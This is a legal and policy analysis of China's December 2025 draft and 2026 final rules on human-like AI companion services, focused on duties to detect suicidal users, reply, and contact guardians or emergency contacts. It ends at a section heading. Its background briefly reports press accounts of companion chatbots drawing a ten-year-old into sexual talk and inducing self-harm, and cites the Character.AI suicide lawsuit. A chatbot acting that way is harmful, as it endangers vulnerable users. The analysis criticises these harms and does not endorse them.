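# Self-harm and suicide intervention duties in China's rules on human-like AI: the December 2025 draft and what became of it

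## What are China's rules on human-like AI, and why did they address suicide?

The Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services (below, the final Measures) are China's national rules for AI that simulates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that interacts emotionally with users. They have been in force since 15 July 2026. The official term is "human-like interactive service" (拟人化互动服务). The best-known kind is the companion chatbot, which people use for a continuing relationship with a virtual friend, partner or relative.

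The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a first draft for comment on 27 December 2025. The draft banned content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If a user explicitly stated an intention to do either, it required a human to take over the conversation and the provider (the organisation or person offering the service to the public) to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, called the human takeover "striking and logistically complicated". The final Measures keep the ban and still require the provider to intervene in a crisis and reach the guardian or emergency contact, but no article requires a person to replace the AI.

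### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The CAC supervises online content and data in China and is also the office of the Communist Party's commission on cyberspace affairs. Before regulating companion chatbots, it led the writing of rules on recommendation algorithms (in force from 2022), synthetic media and generative AI (both from 2023). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, says the final Measures add to these earlier rules rather than replace them, so providers of companion chatbots must comply with all of them. The CAC coordinates enforcement nationally. Providers must file a security assessment, a report on their own safety, with its provincial offices when they launch a service or pass certain numbers of users.

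The CAC issued the draft alone, but it issued the final Measures with four other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Ministry of Public Security; and the State Administration for Market Regulation.

The final Measures, Order No. 21, are a departmental rule (部门规章) in Chinese law, according to Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, in an interview with the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关*, 2026). Ministries and agencies under the State Council, China's cabinet, write departmental rules to carry out national statutes and the State Council's own regulations, both of which rank above the rules. The legislature does not vote on departmental rules. The generative AI rules, Order No. 15, illustrate the procedure. An internal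 meeting of the CAC approved the text in May 2023, six other ministries and agencies agreed to it, and the heads of all seven signed, according to the order that opens 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) (国家网信办 is the CAC's short name in Chinese).

The Measures' modest rank affects both their legal basis and their penalties. China has no statute on AI, as 贾 and 龙 (2026) noted in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary on the draft from the law firm Han Kun, so the regulator had to base its rules on laws made for other purposes. The draft named eight of them, starting with the Civil Code. The final text names four: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the regulations on protecting minors online. Neither list includes the Mental Health Law, so a duty to help a person in a suicidal crisis formally rests on internet and data law. Authorities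 first apply any penalty that an existing statute or regulation provides. They use the Measures' own fines, which are capped at 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), only where there is none.

The rules may last for years despite the word "interim" in their title. The 2023 generative AI rules are also called "interim", and providers must still obey them.

The rules took effect less than seven months after the draft was published. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办) published the draft in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) and accepted comments by email or post until 25 January 2026. While the CAC was revising the text, its technical standards group, TC260, called for submissions for an accompanying standard. The five agencies issued the final Measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July.

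### Which services the rules cover

Article 2 sets the scope in both versions, but that scope changed considerably between them. The draft covered any AI product or service offered to the public within mainland China that simulated human personality traits, patterns of thinking and communication styles, and that engaged in "emotional interaction" with people through text, images, audio, video or other means. It listed no exceptions.

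Read literally, this definition covers almost every public chatbot, since, as Singer and Sheehan noted, nearly all could be described as simulating human traits and most will interact emotionally if a user prompts them to. They added that some articles placed extra duties on "emotional companionship services", a term the draft left undefined, which suggested that the general category was wider. They still doubted that the CAC meant to burden every chatbot, chiefly because the draft also required separate consent before a provider could train models on users' conversations. Applying that requirement to every chatbot would have hurt Chinese AI companies badly.

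The final text is narrower. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, shows three changes in Article 2:

- The emotional interaction must now be continuous (持续性).
- A new paragraph gives examples of what counts: emotional care, companionship and support.
- Another new paragraph excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, provided that they do not involve continuous emotional interaction.

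The proviso in that last paragraph matters more than the list, because a homework helper is exempt only as long as no lasting emotional exchange develops between it and the pupil. Popular accounts tend to draw a cleaner line. 四月 (2026), in *明日起正式生效！你的“AI好友”，多了一层安全屏障*, an explainer for the Shanghai science association, separates virtual lovers, virtual relatives and chatbots for confiding in from tools for office work, study and research, and assures users of the tools that nothing will change for them. That is right as long as no such exchange develops. But plenty of people confide in the same general assistant that drafts their emails, and the article doesn't make clear whether anything will change for them.

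Nor does either version define "emotional interaction", or say how long an exchange must last to be continuous. While the draft was out for comment, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed a test with three criteria, which Singer and Sheehan summarise:

1. The AI has a capability for recognising emotions, and that capability is active.
2. The results of the recognition affect what the model produces.
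3. The model shows a "structured empathetic style".

A dialogue that met any two of the three criteria would count as emotional interaction and fall under the rules. The test is appealing because it depends on how a system behaves in a given conversation rather than on what the company calls its product. A warm tone alone would not be enough. A model that detected a user's sadness and adjusted its answer would meet the first two criteria, even if its style was flat.

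However, a general assistant that screens messages for signs of distress and replies with a hotline number is recognising emotion and changing its output in response. On a literal reading, this safeguard would itself bring the conversation under the rules, so a provider wary of the other duties would have a reason not to build it. A standard based on Hong's idea would need an exception for safety screening, or a threshold that a single crisis message would not meet.

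The final Measures contain no such test, and academic criticism of the definition has continued. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026), of Xiamen University, call the core concept abstract and vague. They propose that regulators look for four signs, not all of which need be present: the exchange runs over many rounds with the same user, the replies draw on that user's history and preferences, the replies go beyond the task to offer comfort or companionship, and the main purpose of the service is the relationship. These signs concern the user's ongoing relationship with the service more than the mechanics of a conversation, which Hong's criteria address, and are closer to the word "continuous" in the final text.

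The scope of the rules determines who bears the suicide duties, which bind only providers of human-like interactive services. A man might use a general assistant for months to plan meals and write letters, then type one night that he intends to kill himself. Under the draft, a regulator could have argued that the exchange became emotional interaction at that moment and that the duties applied. Under the final Measures, the provider can answer that there was no continuous emotional interaction, so these rules did not oblige it to intervene or call anyone. It would probably have nobody to call, since the duty to ask users for an emergency contact when they register also applies only to services within the scope. Both duties would have protected him if he had been writing to a virtual partner instead.

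The rules protect the public within mainland China, so they do not cover a Chinese company's companion app for users abroad. It is less certain whether they cover a foreign company that serves Chinese users. 贾 and 龙 thought the draft's wording could reach services offered from abroad, but Latham & Watkins think the final text probably does not, because the generative AI rules expressly mention foreign providers and the final Measures do not. 董 and 汪 also raise the question of whether a company that only supplies the underlying model to someone else's companion app has any of the duties. The draft defined a provider as an organisation or individual that uses AI to provide these services, and the final text dropped even that definition, leaving the question open.

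### Why the rules deal with suicide

Chinese policy favours companion AI. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy called for faster development of companionship applications, and the final Measures encourage providers to expand into childcare and companionship for the elderly. *人工智能终端落地加速，情感陪伴产品点亮新赛道* (2025), a paper from the research institute CCID (赛迪研究院), describes a market that already included phone apps with cartoon and anime characters, plush toys with a model inside, and humanoid robots sold as companions. The regulators wanted to keep this industry and remove its dangers, and several events had by then shown them what those dangers might be.

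The most prominent Chinese case involves Zhumengdao (筑梦岛), an app on which users talk to AI characters. In June 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV and Legal Daily reported that chatbots on such apps had drawn a ten-year-old girl into sexual conversations and induced her to hurt herself. Regulators summoned the operator for a 约谈, a standard regulatory measure in which officials call in a company's legal representative or another person in charge and demand corrections. 董 and 汪 cite the case as the domestic example of what can go wrong. Their account relies on the press reports, which do not establish how much the chatbots contributed to what the girl did. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, also introduces the draft with the case of an unnamed Chinese girl who harmed herself under the influence of a chatbot's suggestions.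 贾 and 龙 mention media reports that extreme incidents had increased the government's interest in regulating.

Deaths in the United States seem to have mattered at least as much. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that China had not yet had incidents as widely publicised as the American ones, and that Chinese policy discussions frequently cited the lawsuit over a Florida teenager who died by suicide after long conversations on the platform Character.AI. An official commentary published with the draft, by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also named the Character.AI lawsuits among the reasons for regulating. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises the commentary and lists Li's three aims for the rules: to uphold human dignity, prevent addiction and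 dependence, and protect life and safety. *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report published in the month the final Measures took effect, also begins with suicides of American minors and the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI.

In September 2025, after the Zhumengdao case and before the draft, a Chinese standards body issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which set out the risks it saw in AI. These included addiction to and dependence on human-like interactive products, and the products' power to influence users' behavior. Singer and Sheehan attribute the inclusion of these risks to the attention the Character.AI case had received, and regard the draft as acting on them.

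Much of the rest of the draft draws on older rules. China has for years restricted the time that minors may spend on video games, barred them from using phones during school, and made mobile internet providers offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. The 2023 rules on generative AI included only a vague call to prevent addiction. In the draft, the CAC applied the whole set of tools to AI for the first time: a minor mode, controls for guardians, and a reminder after two hours of unbroken use. The suicide duties are different because responding to a suicidal user requires a provider to interpret what that user writes, whereas a game company can enforce a time limit without knowing anything about the player's state of mind.

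The public case for the rules has included survey figures on children's use of AI. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center of more than 8,500 minors across the country. Over 60 percent had used AI, and over 20 percent said that they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (董, 2026), a commentary in Zhejiang Daily, quotes the same answer but says it concerned moments when something was troubling the child, a condition the Xinhua report leaves out. This condition makes the answer a weaker sign of general withdrawal from other people but more relevant to a rule about crises, since it suggests that a fair number of children would take their worries to a chatbot first. The commentary also cites a survey by Kangning Hospital in Wenzhou of more than 40,000 primary and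 secondary pupils, about 13 percent of whom used AI so much that it disturbed their normal lives. Both findings bear on dependence, but neither measures suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

Only two of the 32 articles in both the draft and the final Measures mention suicide or self-harm by name, one in a list of banned content and the other in the provisions on crises. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California and interprets this as a difference in approach. The American laws leave the relationship between user and chatbot to the user's choice and intervene only against extremes such as suicide. The Chinese draft started from the user's vulnerability and tried to shape the whole relationship, so the crisis provisions became one part of a larger scheme against unhealthy attachment.

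### Suicidal ideation, explicit intent and self-harm

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, ranging from a passing wish not to be alive to a worked-out plan. A person can have such thoughts for years without intending to act on them. Explicit intent means a user's clear statement that they mean to carry out suicide or self-harm. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user made such a statement. Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, whether or not the person wishes to die.

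California's law on companion chatbots, as CTILS describes it, requires a crisis referral (a message directing the user to a hotline or similar help) when a user expresses "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The Chinese texts have no separate term for ideation, and they treat suicide (自杀) and self-harm (自残) as a pair. For states of mind short of a declared intention, they use broader phrases without defining them: "extreme emotions" in both versions and "high-risk tendencies" in the draft. A user who writes that life has felt pointless lately may be expressing ideation but has not stated an intent, and under the draft the provider would have had to decide which of those broader phrases, if any, fitted the message.

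## What did the draft require when a user spoke of suicide or self-harm?

Two articles in the draft named suicide and self-harm. Article 7 limited what the AI could write, and Article 11 set out how the provider had to respond to what users wrote. Six more articles supported them with rules on staff, design, minors, elderly users, reporting and the removal of users.

### The ban on encouraging suicide or self-harm

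Article 7 listed seven prohibited activities and a catch-all for other breaches of law. In the CAC's Chinese text, item 5 forbade harming users' physical health by encouraging, glorifying or hinting at (鼓励、美化、暗示) suicide or self-harm, and harming their dignity and mental health through verbal abuse or emotional manipulation. Item 2 banned content that promoted obscenity, gambling or violence or that incited crime. Some press summaries merged the two items. Digital Watch's *China proposes strict AI rules to protect children*, for instance, describes a rule against advice "that could lead to self-harm, violence, or gambling".

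Item 2 banned generating or spreading a type of content, whether or not it hurt anyone, while Item 5 banned harming users by certain means. A provider could therefore have argued that a line glorifying suicide did not break Item 5 unless it damaged somebody's health. The CAC probably did not want such a narrow ban, and City-Yuwa's translation of the equivalent item in the final Measures refers to generating the content.

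"Hinting" is the hardest of the three verbs to apply, because the same line can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. 贾 and 龙 saw a similar difficulty with pictures, since whether an image contains a prohibited suggestion could depend on whether a colour or detail has a special meaning. None of the verbs covers neutral discussion, so a chatbot could still have summarised a novel in which a character dies by suicide, or helped someone write to a bereaved friend.

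Article 7 applied to people who used a service as well as those who provided it (提供和使用). A user who designed a character to urge others towards self-harm would have broken it, but one who confided suicidal thoughts would not, because they weren't encouraging anyone.

### The three paragraphs of Article 11

Each paragraph of Article 11 named something the provider had to have ready in advance, and then the event that called for its use.

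The first paragraph required providers to be able to recognise users' states, to assess their emotions and dependence on the service while protecting their privacy, and to take "necessary measures" to intervene on finding extreme emotions and addiction. The duty to assess applied to every user, including those who had never mentioned suicide. The Chinese conjunction between "extreme emotions" and "addiction" (和) normally means "and", which, read strictly, would have limited intervention to users who showed both. Geopolitechs and CTILS translate it as "or", which makes better sense because a person can be desperate without overusing an app. Singer and Sheehan's examples of the measures are reminders that the user is talking to an AI and prompts to take a break. These suit overuse, but it is hard to see how they would help someone in despair.

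The second paragraph required providers to have reply templates. When a provider found "high-risk tendencies" (高风险倾向) that threatened a user's life, health or property, it had to promptly send a message that calmed the user and encouraged them to seek help, and offer ways to get professional help. The word "property" meant that the paragraph also covered a user about to hand their savings to a fraudster, so one template would not have been enough. The paragraph did not name a hotline or require providers to offer one.

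The third paragraph required providers to have an emergency response mechanism. When a provider found that a user had explicitly proposed suicide, self-harm or another extreme situation, a person had to take over the conversation (由人工接管对话), and the provider had to promptly take steps to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Self-harm triggered the same duties as suicide. "Another extreme situation" could cover other emergencies, perhaps including a threat to kill someone else.

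辛 reads the article as an escalating response in which software detects the risk, then a person intervenes, and finally the user's family or friends become involved. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also calls the framework "tiered". That description is fair as long as it doesn't imply that a provider had to start at the lowest tier. If a user's first message stated an intention to die, the provider would have had to go straight to human takeover. Because that message would also have shown a high-risk tendency, the provider would have had to send the preset reply too, which could have covered the wait for a staff member.

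The third paragraph of the Chinese text required a takeover when the provider *found* (发现) that a user had stated the intention. Both English versions, from Geopolitechs and CTILS, omit "found" and have only "where users explicitly" do so. Under the Chinese wording, a provider whose software missed the message could have argued that it had found nothing and so had no duty to take over. But the first paragraph required providers to be able to recognise users' states, and a system that overlooks a plain statement of intent arguably lacks that ability.

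### Three messages

Three invented messages show how the paragraphs would have divided the work. Assume that the writer is 35 and uses a virtual-partner app.

| Message | Part of Article 11 most likely to apply | What the provider had to do |
|---|---|---|
| "I've felt so low since my grandmother died." | First paragraph: assessment | Assess the user's emotions, and intervene only if they were extreme |
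| "Sometimes I wish I just didn't exist." | Second paragraph: preset reply | Promptly send a calming message that encouraged the user to seek help and offered professional help |
| "I'm going to kill myself tonight." | Third paragraph: human takeover | Have a person take over, and promptly try to reach the guardian or emergency contact |

The message about the grandmother expresses ordinary grief, which few people would call an extreme emotion. The chatbot could have answered in its own words, within the limits of Article 7. The provider still had to keep assessing the user, and a month of such messages at four in the morning might have changed its assessment.

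A user's wish not to exist is much harder to classify, because people write this after an embarrassing day at work as well as when they mean it. A provider could have treated it as a high-risk tendency, an extreme emotion, or a figure of speech that required no response. A careful provider would probably have sent the preset supportive message, since it does little harm if the user was joking. The provider had no duty to bring in a person or telephone anyone, because the user had not stated an intention to act.

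Only the last message clearly required a takeover. The trigger depended on how plainly the user stated an intention, which is an imperfect guide to danger. A man who thanks his virtual partner for everything and writes that she won't hear from him again has stated no intention, yet he may be closer to acting than a teenager who swears she will kill herself if her mother sees her exam marks. Read literally, the draft required a human to take over the teenager's conversation but not the man's. Zhao Wenya, a lawyer quoted in Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*, called the obligations "very strict" and said that identifying suicidal intent was one of the difficulties in carrying them out.

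The wording also fitted badly when a user wrote that they had already hurt themselves, since the user was reporting a past act rather than a planned one. A sensible regulator would have counted this among the other extreme situations.

### How press accounts misdescribed the takeover

The draft required a human to take over only when a user explicitly stated an intention to act on suicide or self-harm. A message that suggested real danger without stating that intention called only for the preset reply, and mentioning suicide triggered nothing by itself. Several reports described the takeover duty as much broader than it was in the Chinese text. NDTV's *China Proposes Landmark Rules To End AI-Assisted Suicide, Self-Harm And Violence* wrongly said that human intervention would become mandatory "as soon as suicide is mentioned".

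The mistake may come from the verb 提出, which can mean either to bring up a subject or to put forward a plan. Singer and Sheehan themselves describe the trigger as a user who "clearly brings up self-harm". But the next word in the Chinese, 实施 ("carry out"), rules out the broader sense, so the user had to propose carrying out the act.

If a mention of suicide had been enough to bring in a person, one would have joined the conversation when a widow wrote about her husband's suicide or a student asked about suicide rates. Bringing in a person is a risk even when the danger is real. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that another person suddenly appearing in a sensitive conversation, which the user had thought private, could make matters worse. The higher trigger at least limited that risk to the cases where there was most reason to bring someone in.

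Other accounts went wrong in different ways:

- Digital Watch has "high-risk chats" about self-harm or suicide passing to a human operator. High risk was the trigger for the preset reply.
- Sixth Tone ties the takeover to minors and elderly users. The Chinese text required it for users of any age, and only the sentence on registration, at the end of the same paragraph, singled out those two groups.
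- heise's *China wants to strictly regulate anthropomorphic AI* comes closer on the trigger, which it gives as users threatening suicide or self-harm. But it has humans who "should be able to take over", which is weaker than the duty in the draft.

Mayer Brown accurately summarizes the draft as requiring preset responses when the provider identifies a risk, and a takeover when a user expresses an intention of suicide or self-harm.

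### Adults with nobody to call

The draft required providers to contact someone whenever a user stated an intention to act, but it required them to collect contact details only from some users. Under the last sentence of Article 11, minors and elderly users had to give details of a guardian or emergency contact when they registered. The 35-year-old in the example did not have to, and a mentally competent adult has no guardian, so the provider would quite possibly have had no name or number for anyone it could contact.

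The draft did not require providers to ask every user for an emergency contact, or require the person who took over a conversation to ask for one, though either could have done so voluntarily. Article 11 also did not require the provider to call the police or an ambulance when it had nobody else to call. For an adult living alone, the takeover would have been the entire emergency response unless the provider chose to do more. The final Measures extend the duty to register a contact to users in general.

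Age is a crude way to decide whose family a provider should be able to reach. 董 and 汪 criticise the final Measures for using a single standard to define vulnerable groups, and propose adding the user's mental state. Their criticism applies even more to the draft, which required a healthy 70-year-old to name a contact but not a 30-year-old with severe depression. The drawback of their proposal is that a provider can learn who has a mental illness only by asking users or inferring it from their conversations.

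Article 13 set a lower threshold for notifying someone when the user was elderly. If a danger to life, health or property arose while an elderly person was using the service, the provider had to notify the emergency contact promptly and offer a channel for psychological support or emergency rescue. The user did not have to state any intention. If a 75-year-old had written the message about not existing, the provider might have had to telephone her daughter, while the 35-year-old would have received only the preset reply. The drafting was also untidy, since Article 11 made elderly users' contact details compulsory at registration, whereas Article 13 told providers only to guide (引导) them to set an emergency contact. Article 13 also barred services from simulating an elderly user's relatives.

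For minors, Article 12 required providers of "emotional companionship services" to get a guardian's explicit consent before the child could use them. Providers also had to let guardians receive real-time safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters, limit time and prevent spending. A parent might have received an alert about a worrying message well before the child stated any intention to act. The draft did not define the "safety risks" that would trigger an alert, so providers would have decided what to alert parents about.

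Article 12 also required providers to identify suspected minors, switch them to a minor mode, and give them a way to appeal. But a 15-year-old who had registered as an adult would not have given a guardian's contact details, and the draft did not require the provider to ask for them after the switch. The provider would still have lacked those details if she then wrote that she meant to kill herself.

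### Staff, design and reporting

Article 8 contained the draft's only general rule on staffing. Providers had to have content management technology and staff suited to the size of the product, the nature of the business and the kinds of people who used it. They also needed plans for major risks and procedures for emergencies. Singer and Sheehan call the staffing rule common sense, but add that some AI companies have failed to do this while their user numbers grew exponentially. Sixth Tone reports that the character app Xingye had 4.6 million monthly users in December 2025 and its rival Mao Xiang had 4.7 million. Article 8 set no ratio of staff to users, and "content management" describes moderators, who delete prohibited material, better than people trained to talk to someone in a crisis.

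Article 9, on design, required providers to be able to protect users' mental health, guide them on emotional boundaries and warn them of dependence. It barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Providers had to design safety measures together with the functions they protected and launch both at the same time, so a company could not have released a virtual partner and added the crisis response months later. Providers also had to monitor the service in operation, correct faults and keep logs as the law required. Those logs could later provide a record of what a chatbot had written to a user who came to harm.

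Article 22 required the provider's security assessment to cover how it identified high-risk tendencies, what emergency measures it took, and the situation regarding human takeover (人工接管情况). The last phrase might mean the arrangements for takeovers or a record of past ones. Geopolitechs translates it as the measures "in place", which fits an assessment due at launch, before any takeovers had happened. On that reading, a provider could have described its procedure without disclosing how often staff stepped in, how long users waited or how many takeovers were false alarms. A separate item covered compliance with Articles 8 to 20, including all of Article 11.

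The draft required a safety assessment when a provider launched a service, changed it substantially, or passed a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It did not require a new assessment every year. The annual requirements were a review of the reports by provincial regulators and an audit of how providers handled minors' personal information. The press misreported this duty too, with NDTV describing annual safety tests and audits for services above either user threshold.

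Under the draft, the authorities would first apply any penalties in existing law to a provider that breached these duties, as they do under the final Measures. If existing law set no penalty, they could issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the breach. They could then suspend the service if the provider refused or the case was serious. As 贾 and 龙 noted, the draft had no fines of its own.

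### Could Article 23 have cut off a person in crisis?

Article 23 applied when a provider found that a user had a "major safety hazard" (用户存在重大安全隐患). The provider then had to take measures such as restricting functions or suspending or ending the service to that user, keep the records, and report to the authorities. Translations of the phrase differ. CTILS has a user who "poses a significant security risk", while Geopolitechs has "major security risks involving users", which could include risks to the users themselves. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so it doesn't make clear whether the user must pose the risk or can be the one at risk. According to 贾 and 龙, when the duty to report arose would depend largely on how "major safety hazard" was interpreted.

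A user who has just said they will kill themselves fits the literal wording quite well. On that reading, the provider had to take one of the listed measures against them, which included ending the service. Ending it could have harmed a user who had turned to the chatbot because they felt unable to talk to anyone else. They would have lost it when they most needed it, and staff would have lost the channel for reaching them. Geopolitechs makes a related point about parents deleting a teenager's chat history, which is that a companion of several years may be the teenager's only outlet and its loss would be very hard to accept.

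The CAC probably meant something else. Article 11 required a person to take over the conversation, which is impossible once the provider has ended it. As a specific rule for suicidal users, it should also prevail over a general one. Article 22 used the same phrase, "major safety hazard", for problems the provider had to correct, not for a user's state of mind. Article 7 also bound users, so Article 23 makes sense as the means of enforcing it against someone who, for example, used a service to spread extremist material or push others towards self-harm.

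A provider could have complied with both articles. Ending the service was only one of the measures listed, so the provider could instead have restricted functions by silencing the AI character while a staff member stayed in the conversation. But Article 23 made no exception for people in crisis, and a company worried about blame for a death might have found it safer to close the account and file a report. The final Measures remove most of the problem by applying the provision to major risks in the service instead of in the user, and they drop the duty to report.

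### What the text left undefined

The CAC may have left some of the gaps for technical standards to fill. Singer and Sheehan describe this as its usual method. The 2023 generative AI rules made broad demands about what models could produce, and TC260 published the testing procedures several months later. For the rules on labelling AI-generated content, the standard was ready in time, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. Anyone trying to comply with the draft as published would have had to settle at least these points alone:

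- **"Explicitly" (明确).** The draft had no test for telling a stated intention from a joke, a line in a role-play or a conditional threat, and did not indicate whether a series of hints could add up to an explicit statement.
- **"Promptly" (及时).** There was no limit in minutes or hours. In the third paragraph of Article 11 the word governs only the contact with family or friends, so the takeover itself had no stated deadline at all. 辛 nevertheless reads the paragraph as requiring contact with the user at the first possible moment.
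- **Who could take over.** The text required only 人工, meaning human labour as opposed to a machine. A counsellor would have qualified, and so would a content moderator or an outside contractor with no training.
- **"Extreme emotions" and "high-risk tendencies".** The choice between these two phrases decided whether the user received a preset reply or some unspecified "necessary measure".
- **Guardian or emergency contact.** Only a list comma separates the two in the Chinese, so a provider with details of both could not tell whether it had to try both. Nor could it tell whether an unanswered call was enough.
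- **What the user would be told.** Article 16 required a prominent notice that the user was interacting with an AI and not a natural person. During a takeover that notice would have been false, and the draft had no rule about changing it or announcing that a person had arrived.
- **How a takeover ended.** No provision settled when the staff member could leave, or whether the AI character could then resume the conversation.

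## What became law in 2026, and how has it been applied?

The CAC and four other agencies left most of those terms undefined when they issued the final Measures on 10 April 2026. They dropped the takeover requirement, which removed the questions of who could take over a conversation and when a takeover ended. The table compares the provisions related to suicide and self-harm. Its entries for the final Measures are based on two full translations, the English one in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* and the Japanese one by City-Yuwa.

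| Subject | Draft (December 2025) | Final Measures (in force July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned content | Art. 7: harming users by encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide or self-harm | Art. 8: generating content that does any of these |
| Distress without a stated intention | Art. 11: "necessary measures" for extreme emotions and addiction; a preset reply for high-risk tendencies | Art. 13: for extreme emotions, promptly generate content that soothes the user and encourages them to seek help |
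| Explicit intent | Art. 11: human takeover, and prompt steps to contact a guardian or emergency contact | Art. 13: necessary intervention, such as providing help, and prompt contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
| Danger to property | Art. 11: a preset reply | Art. 13: for a major loss, the same response as for explicit intent |
| Who must give contact details | Art. 11: minors and elderly users | Art. 12: users in general |
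| Elderly user in danger | Art. 13: promptly notify the emergency contact | Art. 15: respond promptly to requests for help; no separate duty to notify |
| Minors | Art. 12: guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Art. 14: no virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other services if under 14 |
| Restricting or ending service | Art. 23: when a user has a "major safety hazard", with a report to the authorities | Art. 24: when the service has major security risks, with no duty to report |
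| Crisis items in the security assessment | Art. 22: high-risk tendencies, emergency measures, human takeover | Art. 23: extreme situations, emergency response, intervention management |
| Fines | None of its own | Art. 30: 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

### From human takeover to "necessary" intervention

Article 13 gives providers a general duty to identify safety risks to users, while protecting users' privacy, and to respond to those risks. When a provider finds that a user has developed extreme emotions, it must promptly generate content that soothes them and encourages them to seek help. When it finds explicit intent to self-harm or attempt suicide, another extreme situation that threatens life or health, or a major property loss, it must intervene with necessary measures such as providing help, and must promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

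The final text drops the draft's category of "high-risk tendencies". Under the draft, a user who wrote "Sometimes I wish I just didn't exist" would most likely have received a preset reply. Now the provider has to decide whether the message shows an extreme emotion, and if it does, the AI can compose the response. A composed reply can take account of what the user has just written, but the company can't have a psychologist check it before the user sees it, as it could with a fixed message. The word "generate" in the final text probably still allows a provider to insert fixed text. The draft also usefully required the provider to offer ways of getting professional help at this point, whereas the final text requires only encouragement to seek help.

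Once a user has stated an intention to die, the provider could still have a staff member step in as one of the "necessary measures", but the rules, read literally, don't require it. The model could send a hotline number while an automated system texted the emergency contact, who might be the first person to learn of the danger. A cautious provider has some reason to keep staff available, because a regulator could decide after a death that a person should have stepped in.

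At least one prominent scholar still expects humans to intervene. Zhang Linghan heads the institute for AI law at China University of Political Science and Law. In Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), published six days after the Measures took effect, Zhang called the unclear threshold for intervention the greatest difficulty in applying them. One of Zhang's examples was how a platform can tell when a user's emotions require a human to step in, for which there is no quantitative standard.

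The translations also differ on what triggers the stronger response. In Geopolitechs' version, the user "clearly expresses an intention" to commit self-harm or suicide. In City-Yuwa's, the provider finds that an extreme situation, such as carrying out suicide, is clearly shown (明らかに示されている), and the wording doesn't specify that the user must declare an intention. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, paraphrase the trigger more loosely still, as a user who clearly faces a risk to life or health. The difference matters for the man who thanks his virtual partner and writes that she won't hear from him again. He hasn't declared an intention, but a provider could well conclude that his messages clearly show danger.

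Providers have more reason to be wary of another paraphrase in the Han Kun commentary, which says they contact the guardian or emergency contact "when necessary" (在必要时). Neither translation supports this, because "necessary" describes the intervention measures and the duty to contact someone has no such condition. If anything, the final wording is firmer than the draft's, since a provider must now contact someone, not just take steps to do so.

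The draft required a preset reply when a user's property was threatened. The final rules require the provider to intervene and contact the family when a user faces or has already suffered a major property loss. A man who calmly tells his virtual partner that he has just sent his savings to a fraudster therefore triggers the same duties as one who says he will kill himself. Latham & Watkins lists major property loss as an example of a life-threatening situation, but in both translations it is a separate trigger. Neither the draft nor the final rules define how large a loss must be.

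The drafters also separated crises from overuse, which the draft had joined in a single sentence about extreme emotions and addiction. Article 18 now deals with dependence. A provider that sees signs of it must remind the user, for instance with a pop-up, that the content is AI-generated. The provider must also remind anyone who has used the service for more than two hours without a break to watch the time.

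### Why did human takeover disappear?

The CAC does not appear to have explained this publicly. According to Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a CAC official said the Measures aimed to promote the industry's sound development, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's lawful rights. Those aims would fit a text with or without human takeover.

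In Geopolitechs' interpretation, the regulators kept their purpose but relaxed rules that dictated too precisely how companies should operate. Two other deletions support this. The final Measures no longer require annual audits of minors' data, and they no longer bar services from simulating an elderly user's relatives. Singer and Sheehan had also called the takeover logistically complicated in February, so the regulators almost certainly knew about the problem.

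Some of the final rules were stricter than the draft. They banned virtual partners for minors, where the draft had only required a guardian's consent, and extended the collection of contact details to adults of all ages. The regulators may have come to see the family, rather than the company's staff, as the people who should deal with a crisis. Dropping the takeover while making sure every user had somebody to call would fit that view. This is an inference from the two texts, and no official is known to have confirmed it.

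Xin Yanyan, of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, told Legal Affairs Reference that platforms inevitably have to pay attention to users' conditions and intervene. Xin said regulators and companies would have to keep working out in practice how to do so without overriding users' autonomy. So even a sympathetic expert does not regard the revised article as settling how far a provider should go.

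### A contact for every user

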